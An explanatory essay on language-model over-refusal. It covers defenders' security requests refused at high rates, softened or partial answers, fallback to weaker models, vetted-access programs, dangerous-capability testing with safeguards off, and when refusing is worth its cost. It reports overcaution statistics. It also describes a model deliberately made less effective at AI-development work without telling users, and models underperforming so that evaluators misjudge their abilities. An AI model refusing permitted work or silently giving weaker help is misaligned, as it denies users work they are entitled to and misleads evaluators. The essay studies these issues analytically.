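People who defend networks have to discuss attacks, so their requests can look like an attacker's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs.

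Campbell and colleagues conclude that words such as "exploit" and "payload" drive refusals, because models refused 30.5% of requests containing them and 11.2% of the others. But these rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such words, and that those requests account for only about one refusal in eight. Consistent with this, the researchers' classifier predicted refusals well from the overall meaning of a request, but barely better than chance from the suspicious words and claims of authorization.

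The models refused users who said they were authorized more often than users who didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). A model has no way to check this claim, and an attacker can make it too. A company that verifies someone's identity outside the conversation has much better evidence. All three models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products, but telling defenders from attackers is still a problem.

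### Hostile and one-sided text

A team training a filter to recognize online abuse needs examples of abuse, a court translator needs threats translated as threats, and a novelist needs a violent character to sound violent. In all three cases, a softened answer can be worse than a refusal because the user may not notice the softening. A translator who gets a refusal will turn to another tool, but a threat translated as a complaint could mislead a court.

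The closest measurements come from studies with other aims. In the experiment by Lyman and colleagues, aligned models seldom wrote anything negative about a group, even when the prompt called for dislike, so a moderation team would get similarly mild examples from them. Quelle and colleagues found that some models rarely wrote posts for state information operations and others nearly always did, so researchers who study extremism or propaganda would find large differences between products. These refusals obstruct people building propaganda detectors as well as propagandists.

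Speechwriters and debaters rarely face open refusals on American politics, according to the developers' own tests. But some models refuse far more often when asked for a protest flyer against an authoritarian government, and a debater who practises both sides may find that a model argues one more forcefully than the other. Post-training also makes a model's stories more alike, which can matter more to a novelist than an occasional refusal.

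### Partial answers and weaker models

A model can give partial help instead of refusing outright. In the *RefusalBench* tests, models refused 20% of the harmless requests and gave hedged or incomplete answers to almost as many others. Half of the 18 leading models also often gave partial help on dual-use requests. A count of refusals leaves out these partial answers, whether the missing part was dangerous or what the scientist needed.

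Another option is to replace a stock refusal with an explanation. Kim and Kim trained small base models on safe responses that gave only reasons, which reduced false refusals in Llama and raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that Mistral helped with from 49% to 75%. This training didn't make the models easier to attack. Across four tests that included disguised harmful requests, Mistral complied 15% of the time after training on reasons alone, 16% after training on a refusal with a reason, and 27% after training on the stock refusal alone. This study, the one that isolates refusal training, suggests that the reason contributes more to safety than the stock refusal does.

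Anthropic replaces many refusals with an answer from a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, runs with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for restricted requests and harmful answers. When a classifier detects one, a Claude Opus model answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's view that this is "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and its early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

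Refusals were far more common in specialist subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model fell back in about 8% of the tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's, since most customers never ask about either subject.

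Anthropic deliberately blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85% in its own tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

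The security filters changed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its programming tool about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop comes from a policy change rather than better detection, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software. Requests to write exploits, test a network by attacking it, or scan compiled programs for weaknesses still go to Opus. Anthropic says that it deliberately kept a wide safety margin and that these filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

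Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general programming test, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Fable's safeguards therefore lowered its score by about five points, even though a weaker model took over the tasks they blocked.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic began restricting its strongest models in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the release of Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It limited the release to give defenders time to fix such flaws before similar models became common. It later added about 150 organizations in more than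 fifteen countries.

Since June, Anthropic has offered the same model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, and vetted users can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) extends this arrangement to the current versions, released in November. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security teams, which has had three levels of access since October, and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Some vetted defenders don't need Mythos because Anthropic also loosens the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for them, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

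Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2 and about a third of what Mythos Preview cost, so price is no longer the main obstacle to using it. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could be a problem for a hospital or a law firm. Users can also lose access, as they did when US export controls interrupted Mythos 5. Anthropic restored it for a set of American organizations after the government approved.

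OpenAI has a trusted-access program too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programs let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small security firm that doesn't qualify may have to compete with rivals that do. Anthropic's two programs cover only security and the life sciences, so novelists, court translators and researchers of extremism have no program to apply to.

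### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers and governments test whether a model could help someone attack a network or build a biological weapon. Refusals make these tests underestimate that ability. A model that could solve 80% of the tasks but refuses half of them at random scores 40%. Anyone who later gets past the refusals, steals the model or retrains it could get it to solve the full 80%.

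Anthropic therefore tested the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.1 with its cybersecurity safeguards off. Its published results for newer models also label some scores as run without safeguards. On one set of simulated attacks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% "without safeguards" and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Outside testers without this access have to choose how to count a blocked task. Vals AI published one set of scores for Fable 5 that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, but neither measures what Fable 5 could have done on the blocked tasks.

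A model keeps the refusals it learned in training when its filters are turned off. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious programming requests about as often as earlier Claude models did. To measure an ability fully, a laboratory needs a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but has no refusal training. A base model is a poor substitute because most of these tests require many steps of reliable work.

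A model that never refuses may still give worse help than it could. At launch, Fable 5 was deliberately made less effective at helping to develop leading language models, such as by building the systems that pretrain them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to this restriction, which was described in Anthropic's 319-page report on the model. Users were notified when the security and biology filters intervened, but not when this restriction applied. A tester would have recorded a mediocre answer and no refusal, and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

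Here the company chose to weaken the answers, but training could also teach a model to perform below its ability without anyone intending it. Testers can compare versions with and without a known restriction, or briefly train the model on similar tasks. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably already had the ability.

### Four substitutes

| Substitute | What it permits | What it loses | Who can get it |
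|---|---|---|---|
| Base model prompted with examples | Hostile, prejudiced or partisan voices | Reliability on long or complex instructions | Anyone, but not for the leading closed models |
| Helpful-only model | Almost anything the model is able to do | The protection that refusals give if the model leaks | The developer's staff and testers it invites |
| Vetted access | Restricted security or biology work with the strongest models | Some privacy, and certainty of continued access | Approved professionals and organizations |
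| Open-weight model trained for the task | Whatever the training examples cover | Often coherence and general ability | Anyone with suitable data and computers |

A base model works well for writing short texts in a voice that an assistant would soften. It may still refuse if the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant, so a moderation team, for example, should give it a page of comments to continue. It tends to drift off topic in long fiction.

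Training a model for the task can produce more realistic text, though not always better text. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) had GPT-3.5 write political arguments, either with examples in the prompt or after fine-tuning on posts from Twitter or Reddit. The same kind of training works on open-weight models, though GPT-3.5 isn't one. An automatic tool scored how likely readers were to find each text toxic.

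| Toxicity (0 to 1) | Human posts | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.180 |
| Reddit | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.210 |

Churina and Jaidka favour prompting with examples because they want models that support civil debate. Based on the same results, fine-tuning would suit a moderation team better, because the fine-tuned models were about as toxic as real users, while the prompted ones were less than half as toxic. A candidate rehearsing for a hostile audience might also learn more from the fine-tuned version. However, the models trained on Twitter often wrote incoherently, and all these results come from an old model.

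The simplest substitute is often another company's model. If Claude or GPT-5.5 refuses a biologist's harmless request, the biologist could try Gemini or Grok, which refused almost no such requests in the *RefusalBench* tests. Open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 refused even fewer and needed no special training, but they also helped with requests that nobody should fulfil.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

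Whether to refuse a type of request depends on who sends it and what a refusal achieves. Refusing does more good than harm when

p × h × s > (1 − p) × b

Refusing prevents at least as much harm as it causes when p × h × s ≥ (1 − p) × b, where p is the share of requests that come from malicious users, h is the harm a malicious user would do with the answer, s is the share of that harm a refusal prevents, and b is what a legitimate user loses when refused. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, refusing it has to prevent at least 999 times as much harm as one legitimate user's loss. The harm from a possible epidemic easily exceeds that threshold, but the harm from a rude comment doesn't.

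Falling back to a weaker model reduces b, the legitimate user's loss from a refusal. If the weaker model provides 80% of the value, the user loses only a fifth as much, and the threshold falls from 999 to about 200. This works only if the weaker model gives an attacker little useful help.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar weighing for security requests, based on how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it and how technically complex the request is. Judging the content avoids having to guess whether someone who asks a model to scan private code for common flaws is doing a routine check or starting a break-in.

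The case for restriction is strongest in biology. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get anywhere else, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programs. Harmless and harmful research can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

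But s may be small when other models will help. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts at the openly harmful requests. A refusal by a stronger model therefore protects people only to the extent that the model could provide help these three can't. That is a good reason to restrict the most advanced work on the best models, but it does little to justify refusing textbook biology. The benefit also shrinks as open-weight models improve, so restrictions mainly delay harm.

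| Task | Argument for refusing | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions and textbook biology | Weak | Answer |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Strong for the best models | Weaker model for the public, full access for vetted scientists |
| Hardening systems and reading logs | Weak | Answer |
| Writing working exploits | Strong | Vetted access |
| Translating threats | Weak, since the threat already exists | Translate faithfully |
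| Violent fiction | Weak, unless it contains usable instructions | Write the scene and leave out the instructions |
| Abusive text for moderation | Strong only if it targets a real person | Use invented targets |
| Propaganda for research | Moderate, and stronger for large volumes | Small samples, or a model trained for the purpose |
| Speeches and debate practice | Weak for a single text | Write it, and watch for mass production |

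The hardest of these judgements concern text that someone could send to other people. Anyone can write an insult without help, but a model could write thousands of different ones about the same person. Refusing messages that target a real private individual obstructs legitimate users little, because a moderation team can replace the name. If the model refused all abusive language, that team would lose most of what it needs.

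Persuasion is harder because the legitimate text and the harmful text can be identical. Aldahoul and colleagues found that a model told to argue for one side can change people's attitudes, which is what a speechwriter hopes to do. A propagandist might ask for the same text, then for 5,000 variations to post under false names. A model that sees one request can't tell these users apart, but a company that monitors how an account uses its service often can. Nobody can monitor the use of open-weight models this way, so the platforms where the posts appear would have to detect them.
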